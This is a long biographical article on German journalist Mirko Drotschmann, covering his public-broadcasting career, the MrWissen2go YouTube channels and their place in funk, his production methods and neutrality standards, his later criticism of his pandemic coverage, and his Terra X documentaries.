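# Mirko Drotschmann, the journalist behind MrWissen2go and presenter of Terra X

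## Training and early work in radio, print and television

Mirko Drotschmann is a German journalist who explains history, politics and current affairs on YouTube under the name MrWissen2go ("Wissen" is German for knowledge). The channel had around 2.4 million subscribers, according to TU Dortmund University in *How Mirko Drotschmann Imparts Knowledge Via YouTube*. He also presents television documentaries for Terra X, most recently an episode on the history of work, which Hilz (2026) previewed in August 2026 in *YouTuber MrWissen2Go erkundet die Geschichte der Arbeit*.

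Drotschmann was already a working journalist when he started his YouTube channel, MrWissen2go, in 2012. Most of his known employers up to then and in the years just after were public broadcasters. The channel is still better known than the rest of his career. Even ZDF, which broadcasts Terra X, introduced him in 2024 as best known under the name MrWissen2go, in *Mirko Drotschmann*, an interview about a documentary for the 75th anniversary of the Federal Republic.

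### Public broadcasting and the Volontariat

Germany has two large public television organisations, ARD and ZDF. ARD is an association of regional broadcasters that make radio and television for their own parts of the country and together supply a national channel, Das Erste. Drotschmann's career has involved three of them: SWR in the southwest, NDR in the north and MDR in the centre-east. SWR covers the states of Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate and contributes almost 20 per cent of ARD's joint programme, according to a Universität Tübingen report on a student visit to the SWR studios in Stuttgart. Viewers of Das Erste are therefore usually watching a regional station's work. One example is ARD Buffet, a weekday advice show that an SWR team made in Baden-Baden, according to Universität Münster's *Praktikum beim Südwestrundfunk*, an intern's account from 2018.

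ZDF is an independent non-profit corporation under the authority of the sixteen German states and has been on air since 1 April 1963, according to *Johannes Geiger*, the Silbersalz Festival's profile of a ZDF commissioning editor. It has no regional members. ZDF and ARD compete for viewers but jointly run some services, including the children's channel KiKA and the online network funk.

Both organisations are funded mainly by the Rundfunkbeitrag, a compulsory monthly contribution that each household pays whether or not it owns a television. The states set the amount by treaty after an independent commission reviews the broadcasters' stated funding needs. Advertising provides a much smaller share of their income.

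Much of the journalism on these stations comes from freelancers, and each ARD station decides separately whether to take their work. BR, the ARD member in Bavaria, broadcast freelancer Bernd-Uwe Gutknecht's harrowing half-hour radio report on the torture of girls. Other ARD stations turned it down because they expected to lose listeners, Gutknecht recalled in IfKW Munich's *A chat with journalist Bernd-Uwe Gutknecht* (2024). The report later won a media award, and Gutknecht used his acceptance speech to ask those stations to reconsider. Biographies of Drotschmann list several stations from his early career, which may mean that he did small amounts of work for several at once rather than holding a series of full-time jobs.

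Journalists usually move from such work into a settled position through a Volontariat, which, despite its name, is a paid on-the-job traineeship at a publisher or broadcaster. Germany does not license journalists, and anyone may use the title, so a Volontariat at a well-known employer serves much the same purpose as a formal qualification in other professions.

Trainees normally move between desks. Universität Tübingen's *Julian Glonnegger*, a profile of a former student, describes three years at the regional publisher Schwäbisch Media with spells in print, online, television and radio, after which the publisher kept Glonnegger on as a local editor. Few trainees arrive as complete beginners. In its 2025 notice *Volontariat Dokumentation (w/m/d)*, SWR asked applicants for a finished degree and practical experience. The notice is only a rough guide to what SWR expected of Drotschmann, because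 it was for trainees in research and archiving, not journalism, and came out more than ten years after his time.

Journalists often freelance both before and after their traineeship, or Volontariat. Drotschmann's early career followed much the same outline as that of the radio journalist portrayed in *Sebastian Schreiber*, except that Drotschmann was also running a YouTube channel. Schreiber wrote sports reports for a local paper while still at school, paid for university by freelancing at SWR, and did a Volontariat at HR, the ARD member in Hesse. He then spent almost two years at HR as a "fester Freier", a freelancer who works regularly for one newsroom without being on its staff.

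### Karlsruhe, N-Joy and the Stuttgarter Zeitung

The fullest short account of these years is *Mirko Drotschmann*, a speaker biography on the 2016 website of re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. Speakers usually supply or at least approve such texts, so this one is fairly reliable about what he did but less so about exact dates.

Drotschmann was born in 1986 in Malsch, in the district of Karlsruhe in southwestern Germany, and studied history and cultural studies in the city of Karlsruhe. He lived for a time in nearby Ettlingen. In Wissen's *Wissen fragt ...?* (2019), an interview for a library journal, he remembered spending many hours in the Ettlingen public library, reading magazines and borrowing CDs he couldn't afford. He also called himself a great fan of the Badische Landesbibliothek, the state library in Karlsruhe, because of its large holdings.

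He worked as a freelance journalist while he was a student, but re:publica does not name the outlets. According to re:publica, after his degree he was an editor at logo! (ZDF's news programme for children), a presenter at N-Joy (NDR's youth radio station), and a freelance reporter for other radio stations and for the Stuttgarter Zeitung, a daily newspaper in Stuttgart. Wissen also places these jobs after the degree, and adds MDR and SWR.

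Neither account includes dates for his graduation or any of these jobs. Drotschmann turned 27 in 2013, the year re:publica gives for his Volontariat, so the time between his degree and the traineeship was probably short. He had at least three named employers in that period, so some of the work very likely overlapped. The order of the jobs in a biography is not good evidence of the order in which he held them.

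His job titles are the clearest evidence of his daily work. At N-Joy he was a "Moderator", the German word for a presenter, so he hosted on air. For the other stations and the newspaper he was a "freier Reporter", a freelance reporter who finds or accepts stories and is normally paid by the piece. These accounts do not include the names of his N-Joy programmes, the names of the other radio stations or the subjects he covered for the Stuttgarter Zeitung.

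The sources also lack Drotschmann's own memories of radio. In the long interviews of 2019 and 2023, he discusses libraries, false news, research and film-making but not his time on air, so any influence of a youth station on how he talks to young people is a guess. TU Dortmund University reported that he told students in Dortmund he would not use youth slang merely because his audience was young, but he was talking about his videos.

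In Drotschmann and Carrapatoso's *Mir ist wichtig, objektiv und neutral zu informieren, nicht zu manipulieren* (2023), an interview for a teachers' journal, Drotschmann said that he had relatively seldom had the chance to use his history degree as a journalist. He gave this as part of his main reason for starting MrWissen2go in 2012. Little of his radio and newspaper reporting was apparently about history.

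### logo!, the SWR Volontariat and MDR

Drotschmann worked for logo! in two separate periods. After his degree, he was a "Redakteur", a newsroom journalist who typically selects, writes and prepares items. The title is usually translated as "editor" but does not imply seniority. He returned as a reporter in October 2014.

The programme explains the day's news to children, who may not know what a parliament or a ceasefire is. Tim Schreder, one of its presenters, said in the same 2023 issue of the teachers' journal that carried Drotschmann's interview that his task was to present current events simply and intelligibly. He added that people who have understood the background at school find it easier to follow the news. Of Drotschmann's early jobs, this one is closest to his later work on YouTube, where he also explains current events to people who may lack the background. He did not draw this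 connection himself in his interviews of 2017, 2019 and 2023. The channel was already two years old by October 2014, so only his first period at logo! could have shaped how it began.

Drotschmann did his Volontariat at SWR between the two periods. The usual date for it is 2013, though re:publica is the only one of these accounts to give it. In the English version, he completed the programme in 2013, but the German verb, "absolvierte", can mean either that he finished it that year or that he did it then. A Volontariat often lasts longer than twelve months, so he may have either started or finished in 2013. If he finished that year, most of a year or more passed before he became a reporter at logo!, presumably filled with freelance work. If he started that year, he may have moved to logo! almost directly afterwards.

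The other accounts do not settle the date of his SWR traineeship. Wissen lists SWR among his employers but gives no date and does not mention a traineeship, and Drotschmann did not discuss it in the 2023 interview. It is safest to say that he trained at SWR in or around 2013, before October 2014. None of these accounts records which desks he worked on. If that date is roughly right, he was publishing on YouTube before he finished his training, and perhaps before he started it.

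Drotschmann worked at logo! for some years. *Internet heroe* (2017), a portrait published that July, describes him as still reporting for the programme and gives his main occupation as journalist and producer. He said he answered comments on his videos during his lunch break. By April 2019, Wissen was writing about logo! and all his other early jobs in the past tense. This suggests that he had left by then, but it is weak evidence for when.

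While working on logo!, he also began explaining history on television for MDR, which broadcasts to Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia in the former East Germany. The starting date is again uncertain. In 2016 re:publica mentioned a history slot in an MDR magazine show without naming the show, and a year later *Internet heroe* described him as the presenter of MDR Zeitreise ("journey through time"). These may be the same job, or the slot may have grown into a programme.

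One example of the MDR Zeitreise format is an edition on Erich Honecker, who led East Germany for most of its last two decades. According to ZZF Potsdam's *Erich Honecker*, it runs for just under half an hour and includes interviews with the economic historian André Steiner and Honecker's biographer, the historian Martin Sabrow. Both worked at ZZF Potsdam, a research institute. It is unclear whether Drotschmann presented this edition.

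With the programme, Drotschmann changed both employer and subject. The television job was in the field he had studied, which he had rarely been able to use in his previous years as a journalist. According to *Internet heroe*, he got the job because colleagues had seen him on YouTube.

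## The YouTube channels and their move into funk

The MrWissen2go account on YouTube dates from 14 May 2012, according to vidIQ's *MrWissen2go YouTube Channel Stats*. In the 2023 Drotschmann and Carrapatoso interview, Drotschmann gave three reasons for starting it. He loved history but rarely got to talk about it in his job, and in 2012 German-language YouTube had nothing on the subject apart from some television documentaries. He also wanted to try out journalism on the platform, which few people were doing in German at the time. And he thought the videos might be useful, because as a pupil he would have liked a place online to watch explanations of world events and the topics from his lessons.

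He was looking back over eleven years, but the early videos fit his account. *Internet heroe* reported in 2017 that he at first covered only history, for school pupils and new university students with gaps in their knowledge. His video on the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that collapsed in 1933, had about 950,000 views by then and was one of his most watched. His wife already had a YouTube channel about beauty, and a video they made together brought him about 1,000 subscribers in the first week. He most feared hate mail from teachers asking whether he thought he could do their job better, but the messages he got were mostly friendly.

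He later added current affairs because viewers asked for them. In 2016, re:publica described his videos as a mix of history tutoring, explanations of the Greek debt crisis and of Pegida (the anti-Islam protest movement that began in Dresden in 2014), and tips on motivating yourself to study. A year later, they also covered whether climate change was a lie and foreign election campaigning in Germany.

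According to Wissen, Drotschmann started #YouGeHa, short for "YouTuber gegen Hass" (YouTubers against hatred), in January 2015 as a campaign with videos against xenophobia and homophobia. Pegida was drawing its largest crowds that month, so the marches may well have prompted the campaign. It openly took a side, whereas most of his work on the channel explained topics.

The channel earned Drotschmann little, although it had more than half a million subscribers. In July 2017 he was spending up to 30 hours a week on it alongside his main job, and he called it a time-consuming hobby. YouTube gave him a share of the income from advertisements shown before his videos, perhaps 1,000 euros a month. At 30 hours a week, that is less than eight euros an hour before costs, below the German minimum wage of the time (8.84 euros). Many YouTube stars earn most of their money from partnerships with companies,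 but Drotschmann refused these because he thought them inappropriate for journalistic and educational content.

### How funk works

From 2012 the public broadcasters considered merging two small digital channels, EinsPlus and ZDFkultur, into a television channel for young people, according to bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. In 2014 the plan changed to an online service. *Jung, digital, unkonventionell* (Bien, 2022) dates the decision to October of that year and attributes it to the premiers of the German states, who set the remit of public broadcasting by treaty. funk has said it exists because people under 30 watch less and less television, and public television least of all.

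The funk network went online on 1 October 2016 with about 40 "formats". A format is a series with its own name and style, and usually its own hosts and YouTube or Instagram channel. According to funk's report on its first two years, ARD holds two thirds of the project and ZDF one third, with SWR in the lead. A central office in Mainz decides on the overall programme and handles technology, design and marketing. Individual ARD stations and ZDF departments supply the formats and are editorially responsible for them.

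For each format, the two sides agree on a running time, targets and the kind of content. funk can drop a format that misses its targets or does nothing to support the other formats, and some end because the host wants to do something else. In those first two years, funk started about 90 formats and closed about 30. Brinkmann (2025) reports in *Die Politik-Erklärer\*innen* that the number of formats fell from 76 in 2019 to 54 in 2024, which funk put down to budgets that had not kept up with costs.

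funk publishes mainly on platforms that belong to other companies, such as YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat. It also puts everything on its own website, and since October 2020 its programmes have been in the streaming libraries of ARD and ZDF as well. The reasoning is that people under 30 rarely go looking for a broadcaster's website, so the broadcaster has to go to them. This seems to have worked. In 2018, 66 per cent of 14- to 29-year-olds knew funk or at least one of its formats. For the years 2023 to 2025, slides by Philipp Schild, funk's head of programming, put that share at between 86 and 89 per cent.

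funk gives up some control by publishing on YouTube. Under MrWissen2go's channel description, it warns viewers that it has no influence on the platform's data protection terms or on how YouTube collects and analyses their data. Bien adds that public broadcasters help these mostly American platforms grow by supplying them with content.

Old videos stay easy to find on YouTube, which is an advantage for someone who explains history. funk normally keeps its videos online without a time limit, and in September 2018 about 59 per cent of its YouTube views went to videos more than 30 days old.

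### MrWissen2go under ZDF

MrWissen2go joined funk in 2017, most likely in late summer. On 10 July of that year, *Internet heroe* still described it as a private channel funded by advertising. Brinkmann, who studied funk's political explainer formats for the Otto Brenner Stiftung, a trade union's research foundation, dates the channel's first funk video to 8 September, so the move should have happened around then. In July, Drotschmann had announced that he would present all the larger parties and their programmes before the German parliamentary election on 24 September. He probably went from private YouTuber to public broadcaster in the middle of that series.

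ZDF is the broadcaster responsible for the channel, according to Brinkmann. Drotschmann already worked for ZDF as a reporter for logo!, which may have made the arrangement easier.

Drotschmann brought funk an existing audience. The network's total YouTube subscriptions grew from 1.4 million at its launch to 4.7 million a year later, a rise that presumably includes MrWissen2go's half a million. Several of funk's other successes, including Phil Laude's comedy channel, also had a YouTube following before they joined.

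The biggest change for Drotschmann was probably his source of income. funk carries no advertising and is funded by the household broadcasting contribution, so he had to give up the income from YouTube's advertisements. funk argues that anyone who wants to earn money on these platforms has to stay "advertiser-friendly", and that public funding lets young creators live from their work without doing so. This is a fair point about YouTube in general, but it applies only partly to Drotschmann. Public money probably gave him more time rather than more freedom, because he had already refused sponsors and made videos about Pegida while he was on his own.

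He also gave up some independence, since as a private YouTuber he had no editor above him. In the Drotschmann and Carrapatoso interview he said that both his channels were public-service channels, so clear rules applied to him, including the duty to present controversial matters as controversial. TU Dortmund University reported in 2026 that he still chooses the topics and writes the scripts for MrWissen2go himself.

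In June 2023 DIE DA OBEN!, a political funk format made for ARD, caused a row by posting a picture on Instagram that grouped two leading conservatives, Friedrich Merz and Markus Söder, with two politicians of the far-right AfD as people who "are right-wing". Bettina Schausten, ZDF's editor-in-chief, said the post would not have passed ZDF's approval process. If she was describing normal practice, ZDF's responsibility for its funk formats involves checking their material before publication, presumably including Drotschmann's videos.

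Supervisory bodies oversee the editors. According to Schild's slides, an SWR committee supervises the funk programmes that SWR produces, and most of its members are much older than funk's audience. The equivalent for a ZDF format would be ZDF's Television Council, whose members represent the states, churches, unions and other groups.

In the same row, Stefan Müller, a senior member of parliament for the conservative CSU, demanded that funk be closed, arguing that compulsory fees should not pay for left-wing agitation. Drotschmann had nothing to do with the post, but MrWissen2go would also have lost its place if funk had closed.

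The network also gives its hosts other work. Drotschmann was one of the interviewers on Kreuzverhör ("cross-examination"), a series of interviews with leading politicians that ran in 2021 and 2022. Before the 2021 federal election, leading candidates from every party in parliament appeared on the show and took half an hour of questions on subjects such as climate, education and inequality.

funk also expects a format to leave once its audience has grown too old. This was no problem for MrWissen2go in its early years there: PASCH-net, a website for schools abroad that teach German, gave the average age of its viewers as 19 to 21. But a viewer who was 20 in 2017 turned 29 in 2026, so Drotschmann has to keep finding new teenagers.

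### The origin of MrWissen2go Geschichte

The best available date for the separate history channel under its present name, MrWissen2go Geschichte, is 2019. Brinkmann, working from funk's press pages, lists it as a funk channel from that year. Carrapatoso dated the channel to 2016 in a question to Drotschmann, and he did not correct her, but that date is probably wrong. The portraits of him from 2016 and July 2017 mention only one channel, with the history videos on it, and MrWissen2go itself did not join funk until 2017.

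The history channel may have had a forerunner. Brinkmann's list of former funk formats also includes one from 2017 called Musstewissen, roughly "you've got to know this", a name that would suit a series for schools. If the channel was renamed in 2019, that would explain why people remember an earlier start. This is only a guess, because the list does not connect Musstewissen with Drotschmann. Even if it is right, the channel would date back to 2017, not 2016. Carrapatoso may have been thinking of the year funk itself began.

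Whatever its exact origin, the second channel took up the subject Drotschmann had started with in 2012. Unlike the first, it has a team of writers.

### Subscribers and views

MrWissen2go alone had over 500,000 subscribers in July 2017, according to *Internet heroe*. For the same channel, vidIQ recorded 2.34 million on 23 July 2025, and TU Dortmund University gave about 2.4 million in January 2026. The channel therefore gained roughly 100,000 subscribers a year in its first five years and well over 200,000 a year after that.

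It is hard to say how much of this is due to funk. Its formats recommend one another, and its hosts appear in each other's videos, which must have helped. But the period of faster growth also includes the pandemic, when schools closed, many pupils turned to YouTube, and funk put together a playlist for learning at home. Drotschmann told his audience in Dortmund that people had approached him on the street more often since then.

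Views measure something else, namely how often people play the videos. Bien has the most exact numbers, for 2021:

- **MrWissen2go:** 51.5 million views on YouTube and 6.2 million hours of watching
- **MrWissen2go Geschichte:** 51.2 million views on YouTube and 5.7 million hours of watching

The history channel was almost as popular as the main one. Views on both lasted about seven minutes on average. Together they accounted for about 7.5 per cent of funk's YouTube views that year, a large share for two of around 60 formats. Neither was among funk's ten most viewed formats on Instagram, where politics and satire did better.

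By 2023 the two channels were reaching up to twelve million views a month, according to the introduction to the Drotschmann and Carrapatoso interview. The average for 2021 works out at about 8.6 million a month, but the two figures can't be used to calculate growth because the later one describes a good month and includes the history channel's Instagram account. Instagram counts a view after three seconds, while YouTube counts one only after 30.

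Neither measure gives the number of viewers. A pupil revising for an exam may add ten views in an evening without subscribing, and some of the 2.4 million subscribers will have stopped watching years ago.

### The channels in late 2026

MrWissen2go is still active and part of funk. On 5 November 2026, ZDF's *MrWissen2go* page carried the funk label and a new video about the Republicans' defeat in the American midterm elections. The page gives the years "2017-2026", which appears to be the date range of the videos and not an announcement that the channel is ending.

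MrWissen2go Geschichte has probably left funk. Brinkmann lists it as a funk channel only until 2023, whereas TU Dortmund University wrote in 2026 that both channels belonged to funk. Brinkmann is the better source because the list comes from funk's own records of current and former formats, while the university mentioned the matter only in passing.

The history channel has not closed, though. Drotschmann showed its viewing data in his Dortmund lecture and spoke of his work with its writers in the present tense. A format can leave funk and stay in public broadcasting, as the comedian Aurel Merz's did when it moved to ZDF at the end of 2021. The history channel most likely made a similar move.

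## How the videos are made and what standards he sets

Drotschmann makes the MrWissen2go videos mostly by himself. According to TU Dortmund University, he told students in Dortmund that he films in his basement and that one video usually takes him a week. MrWissen2go Geschichte has a larger staff.

He explained his methods most fully in the 2023 Drotschmann and Carrapatoso interview, which appeared in a journal for teachers. He was describing his own work to readers who may well show his videos in class, so he had some reason to stress care and neutrality.

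### From the topic to the closing question

Like other journalists, he takes most of his topics from the news, but he also makes videos that aren't prompted by an event. He gave the example of a video about what happens if climate change escalates. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, had recently published a new report, but his video came out too late to be connected with it. He made it because he thought the subject mattered. This approach makes sense for climate, which changes slowly and might otherwise come up only after a flood or a heatwave.

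He called the climate crisis the most important topic in the world and said he tries to regularly give it a video of its own. He also brings it into videos on other subjects, such as China's ambitions, what Germany would do if gas ran short, and whether nuclear power stations should run longer.

He rarely starts his research from nothing, because he follows current affairs for a living. The hard part is knowing when to stop. He said he could read 30 studies and talk to 20 experts on climate, but then he might as well write a book. He tries to learn enough to inform other people. He draws on his degree, on conferences and on specialists he knows, and he skims studies for their main points instead of reading them in full.

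Drotschmann's rule is that he must understand a topic before he explains it, since people who are only half informed pass on half-baked information. He has dropped topics that he found during research were too big for him. Skimming studies is normal for anyone who makes a video in a week, but it conflicts with this rule because a reader who goes straight to the main findings can easily miss their limitations.

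Drotschmann usually chooses the title before he starts on a video, which gives him a point to come back to. He advised teachers who make their own videos to also use a guiding question, like the one in a university term paper. Such a question helps him decide what to leave out, and in the climate video it was also the title. He warned the teachers against trying to cover everything about a subject, because the videos then become far too long.

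Choosing a title early has a drawback when the title contains the answer. He described another of his examples, "Wie China die Weltherrschaft übernehmen will" (how China wants to take over the world), as a question, but its wording presupposes that China wants to dominate the world. If he chose that title before doing the research, he would have had to be ready to drop it. He said he "mostly" settles the title early, so he may well change some of them.

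In the script he tries to connect the subject with viewers' own lives. If you tell people in Germany that glaciers are melting and the sea is rising, he said, they will answer that they don't notice any of it. He would instead talk about how far the water has risen around the German islands in the past 50 years, and say that the island where you spent your summer holiday might not exist in another 50 or 60. He recommends the same approach for history lessons.

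He can finish a video on an urgent topic in six hours, but he told the Dortmund students that they could spot these videos because he had edited them himself. So someone else normally does the editing. Six hours leave little time for research, so he can follow his rule about understanding a subject first only if he already knows it well.

He also reviews each video critically, asking himself whether he has gone too far or whether viewers could misunderstand something. If so, he makes it more precise. This check is useful but limited, because an author tends to overlook the same things twice. ZDF's approval process would be a second check, though he did not mention it.

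Many of the videos end with questions to the viewers. Drotschmann wants them to engage with the topic, judge it critically and form their own opinion. Viewers can answer in the comments, and he named the chance to comment as one reason learning on social media works so well.

### The team behind MrWissen2go Geschichte

The history channel has a team of writers and its own producer, Andreas Sommer. Sommer has a bachelor's degree in history and trained as a journalist at the ifp, a journalism school in Munich, according to *Andreas Sommer, B.A*, a University of Mannheim profile of a former student. Sommer then interned at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the children's magazine GEOlino and logo!. Around the start of 2021, Sommer joined the production company objektiv media as a working student, at first making Instagram posts for Terra X. Sommer left a master's degree when the company offered a full-time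 job.

Drotschmann was managing director of objektiv media when TRANSFER Magazine interviewed him about new technology, after an event in November 2019, for *It's important to really make sure everyone's on board*. If he still is, the history channel's producer works for a company he runs.

Sommer also mentions looking after "other Terra X web projects", which implies that the history channel is a Terra X project too. This is further evidence that it has left funk.

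The larger team probably suits the subject. A video about the Weimar Republic has to get many small details right, and pupils may still use it years later, so it helps if several people trained in history or journalism work on it. With a larger team, Drotschmann also presents material that others have researched and at least partly written, so his rule about understanding a topic first must depend partly on how well he checks their work.

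### How viewing data changed the videos

YouTube shows channel owners when viewers leave a video, which parts they replay and what seems to interest them most. Drotschmann said this helps him a great deal in planning his videos.

His main example was the introduction. He used to begin with a minute or two about his own life, until he noticed that viewers did not care and switched off. Now he starts with the topic, without saying hello. The change makes sense because viewers watch for seven minutes on average, and a two-minute anecdote would have taken up more than a quarter of that time.

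The data are harder to interpret in the middle of a video. A pupil may replay a passage because it is interesting or confusing, and may leave out of boredom or after finding the answer to a homework question. Some passages, such as an objection to the main argument or a warning that the numbers are uncertain, may lose viewers but still be necessary, so cutting everything that loses viewers would make the videos worse.

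Drotschmann seems to be aware of this. He told the Dortmund audience that he depends on what the large platforms show people and what people click on, but that he should not get too carried away by the algorithms. As a journalist in public broadcasting, he also has to stay relevant and reliable. He has been fairly open about the data. Heidelberg University's *MrWissen2Go visits the International Study Center* (2025) reports that he talked about view counts and watch time in a lecture to international students in May 2025.

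Most of the other changes since 2012 have been to the look and structure of the videos. He said the design had become much more professional but his basic method had changed comparatively little.

### Neutrality, controversy and opinion

German teachers have a well-known set of principles for political education, the Beutelsbach Consensus, which goes back to a conference in the town of Beutelsbach in 1976. It has three parts:

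- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion and so keep them from forming their own judgement.
- They must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- They should enable pupils to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it.

Drotschmann said he had the luxury of not being a teacher, so the Consensus does not bind him. He accepts its second principle anyway because the rules of public broadcasting also include it. He said journalists and teachers do not differ much on this point. He also comes close to the first and third principles when he says young people should question everything, including what he tells them, and learn to defend their own opinions in a critical discussion.

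He sees the main difference in how freely he can give an opinion. He sometimes says what he thinks in a video, including about politics, while people might criticise a teacher for doing so. The Consensus forbids teachers to impose their opinions on pupils, not to have or express them. A clearly labelled opinion video could therefore meet even the standards for schools, especially if the teacher presented another view alongside it.

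Drotschmann now makes very few opinion videos. He said that he used to make them more often, always labelled, but had become much more reserved than "four or five years ago", which would be around 2018 or 2019. The channel had already joined funk by then, so the rules of public broadcasting can't fully explain the change. He said that he had become more sensitive and was trying harder to be objective and neutral. The growing use of his videos in schools may also have played a part, since a pupil who has to watch a video in class can't choose another channel.

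He also said that pictures and certain wording can stir up strong emotions, and that he does not want to manipulate people with either, consciously or unconsciously. Yet he wants to reach pupils' hearts, as he put it, when he explains why a topic matters to them. The island example shows how close this can come to manipulation. He said only that an island might disappear, but pupils will probably remember the lost island and forget the "might". Mainstream projections put sea level rise by the 2070s at well under a metre, which would threaten the low, weakly protected islands of the North Sea far more than the large holiday islands. The example is vivid and not exactly wrong, but it would need a sentence of explanation to meet his own standard.

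He does not think neutrality requires giving every claim equal time. On climate, he mainly wants viewers to know the facts and to recognise fakes and conspiracy stories, which he thinks are very common. He also wants to report without ideology and to mention things that don't fit a particular narrative. This seems the right way to apply the rule about controversy, because people can reasonably disagree about how fast Germany should give up gas, but not about whether the planet is warming. His choice of topics is less neutral. He returns regularly to climate because he considers it the most important subject in the world, which is a defensible judgement.

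His interview with TRANSFER Magazine is harder to reconcile with his wish only to inform. He had just hosted an event on autonomous flying for the Ferdinand-Steinbeis-Institute, and he argued that people who know the facts about new technology are more open to it. He hoped information would keep Germans from rejecting it straight away and help them see it optimistically, whereas in his videos he says he wants people to reach their own conclusions. Knowing more about a technology can also make people more worried about it. He was cautious himself, saying he would ride in an autonomous car from Berlin to Munich but board an autonomous aircraft only with an emergency pilot.

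According to the same interview, objektiv media produces for broadcasters, federal authorities, businesses and NGOs. Drotschmann therefore has a possible conflict of interest, because he explains federal politics as a journalist while running a company with federal clients. Viewers have good reason to ask how he keeps his journalism separate from his client work, though this does not show that any client has influenced a video.

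His last standard is accuracy. He admitted that mistakes still happen occasionally, such as a country shown incorrectly on a map, a number missing from a caption or an outdated figure. He tries to correct them "as far as possible". That qualification matters because a YouTube channel owner can't replace a published video with a new version at the same address. A correction in the description or comments is easy to miss, especially when a teacher shows the video to a whole class.

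### In the classroom

When schools closed during the pandemic, teachers sent their classes lists of links to YouTube videos. Drotschmann told the Dortmund audience that schools still show his videos. Pupils watch the history channel particularly often, and teachers recommend it.

At Heidelberg University's Studienkolleg, which prepares applicants from abroad for a German degree, students use his videos to prepare for lessons, review them and revise for exams, including the final exam they need for admission. One student, Asia Vilenskaia, wrote that she had previously known him only from the videos in her history classes. At his lecture, the students asked him how the channel is funded and how he deals with sensitive subjects. These students are a special group because they are learning history and politics in a foreign language. They can pause and replay a video as often as they like, which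 they can't do with a teacher.

Drotschmann hears from pupils more often than from teachers. He visits schools and gives talks and workshops at training courses for teachers, and uses what he learns there to make the videos fit better into lessons. But he said these conversations had not really changed his approach.

His popularity with teachers and the lists of links don't show how much pupils learn. A class may enjoy a clear ten-minute summary and remember little of it a week later. The summary also spares pupils some of the work they would otherwise do, such as deciding what is important in a long text. His closing questions could help with this if the teacher stops to discuss them.

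### His criticism of his own pandemic coverage

In July 2026 Drotschmann criticised his own work during the pandemic in an interview with Paul Ronzheimer, deputy editor-in-chief of the tabloid Bild. The Catholic news site kath.net summarised and quoted the interview in *YouTube-Star "MrWissen2go" räumt Fehler bei Corona-Berichterstattung ein* (2026). Drotschmann said he wished he had addressed some things more critically, especially the school closures. He could now hardly justify some other measures, such as compulsory masks at concerts in open fields. He said that Germans had harmed themselves in ways that were far from healed, and that the media had "definitely" played their part.

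He was thinking mainly of children and teenagers, who in his view had been left "extremely" alone. He said, in a comparison he called very polemical, that public offices had long had air filters while pupils still sat in masks and lessons kept being cancelled. He considered closing schools and nurseries a mistake and pointed to a massive rise in mental illness among young people since the pandemic. This rise may have several causes, so it does not by itself prove that the closures were wrong.

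He also thought the media had lost trust, and not only among the young. According to kath.net's summary, he said they had mostly represented the opinion of those in government. People in eastern Germany found this especially suspicious because it reminded them of a time when the media said the same things as the politicians. Under the East German dictatorship, the state and the ruling party controlled the press.

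Drotschmann says he holds back his opinions in his videos, but he apparently doesn't do so in interviews. In this one, he complained about run-down school buildings with dirty toilets and worried that children who start school with poor German, and do not improve, will later struggle to complete vocational training.

According to the article's headline, he admitted "errors", which goes further than the words it quotes. He regretted not having been critical enough, but he did not withdraw a factual claim or name a video that was wrong. Unlike an incorrect map, that failing could not be repaired with a correction under the video.

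The duty to show controversy is the one of his own standards most at stake. German paediatric associations were already calling for schools to reopen in May 2020, so experts disagreed publicly during the closures. His videos fell short of that standard if they left out such objections. If they reported the objections and he only wishes he had pressed them harder himself, he met the standard, and his regret is more about having been too reserved.

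## Terra X, other public roles and awards

On television, Drotschmann mostly presents films that other people make. The best known are for Terra X, ZDF's brand for documentaries on history, archaeology, nature and science. ZDF first broadcast the series on 17 January 1982 as ZDF Expedition and renamed it Terra X in 2008.

Terra X's regular slot is Sunday evening at 7.30. In an undated catalogue for producers, probably from 2021 or early 2022, ZDF's commercial subsidiary ZDF Studios counted 42 films of 45 minutes a year, with about four million viewers each and a market share of around 14 per cent. An average film costs about 250,000 euros.

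Four million people watching a 45-minute Terra X film add up to three million hours of viewing. By Bien's count, people watched Drotschmann's main channel, MrWissen2go, for 6.2 million hours in all of 2021, about as much as two ordinary Sunday films. The films Drotschmann presents may do better or worse than the average.

### How he came to Terra X

Drotschmann probably presented his first Terra X film between 2018 and 2021. In *Wissenschaft in ZDF und 3sat*, a brochure from about 2018, ZDF named Dirk Steffens, Harald Lesch, Andreas Kieling and Christopher Clark as popular Terra X presenters, but not Drotschmann. This is only weak evidence that he had not yet started, because the four were examples and ZDF could easily have left out a newcomer. ZDF Studios later called him a "Terra X presenter" in its catalogue.

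ZDF Studios also wrote that he suited the job because, as a historian and as MrWissen2go, he knows the subject very well and can explain complicated matters in an understandable and entertaining way. This was advertising, but the reasons are plausible, although "historian" is a little generous for someone who has a history degree and works as a journalist. Drotschmann's strength is explaining other people's research, whereas Lesch, an astrophysicist, and Clark, a historian, are professors with the authority of having done their own.

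ZDF presumably also hoped he would attract some of his young YouTube viewers, though ZDF Studios did not give this as a reason. ZDF's television audience is much older than funk's.

### Timefreeze and other historical films

Timefreeze is a series of three 45-minute films, each about a turning point in history: Caesar's assassination in 44 BC, the attack on the Bastille prison in Paris in 1789, and Napoleon's defeat by a coalition at Leipzig in 1813. Actors re-enact the events, and visual effects freeze the scene at the decisive moment. Drotschmann then walks through the set, meets the people involved and explains what is happening. Experts add context in separate interviews.

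The technique suits events that people know mainly as a single picture, such as the storming of the Bastille. The film examines, among other things, whether the attack was really so heroic and why it became a symbol. These are fair questions, since the prison held only seven inmates that day.

A re-enactment can show only one version of events at a time, though. Most of the surviving accounts of Caesar's death were written a century or more later, and they disagree about the number of wounds and whether he said anything as he died. Pausing the scene at least lets the presenter say which parts are guesswork. In its own description, ZDF Studios wrongly called Leipzig the biggest battle in the world's history. It was the largest in Europe before the First World War.

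Drotschmann also made History 360°, a four-part history of humankind, with Harald Lesch. According to *human history*, an undated entry in the film industry directory Crew United, the series covers 300,000 years in 180 minutes. The two presenters ask when people began to clear forests, build cities and fight wars, and where religion and the idea of human rights came from. The series is probably part of Terra X, since Lesch regularly presents Terra X and the episodes are the usual length for it.

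### Testing what Germans know about their history

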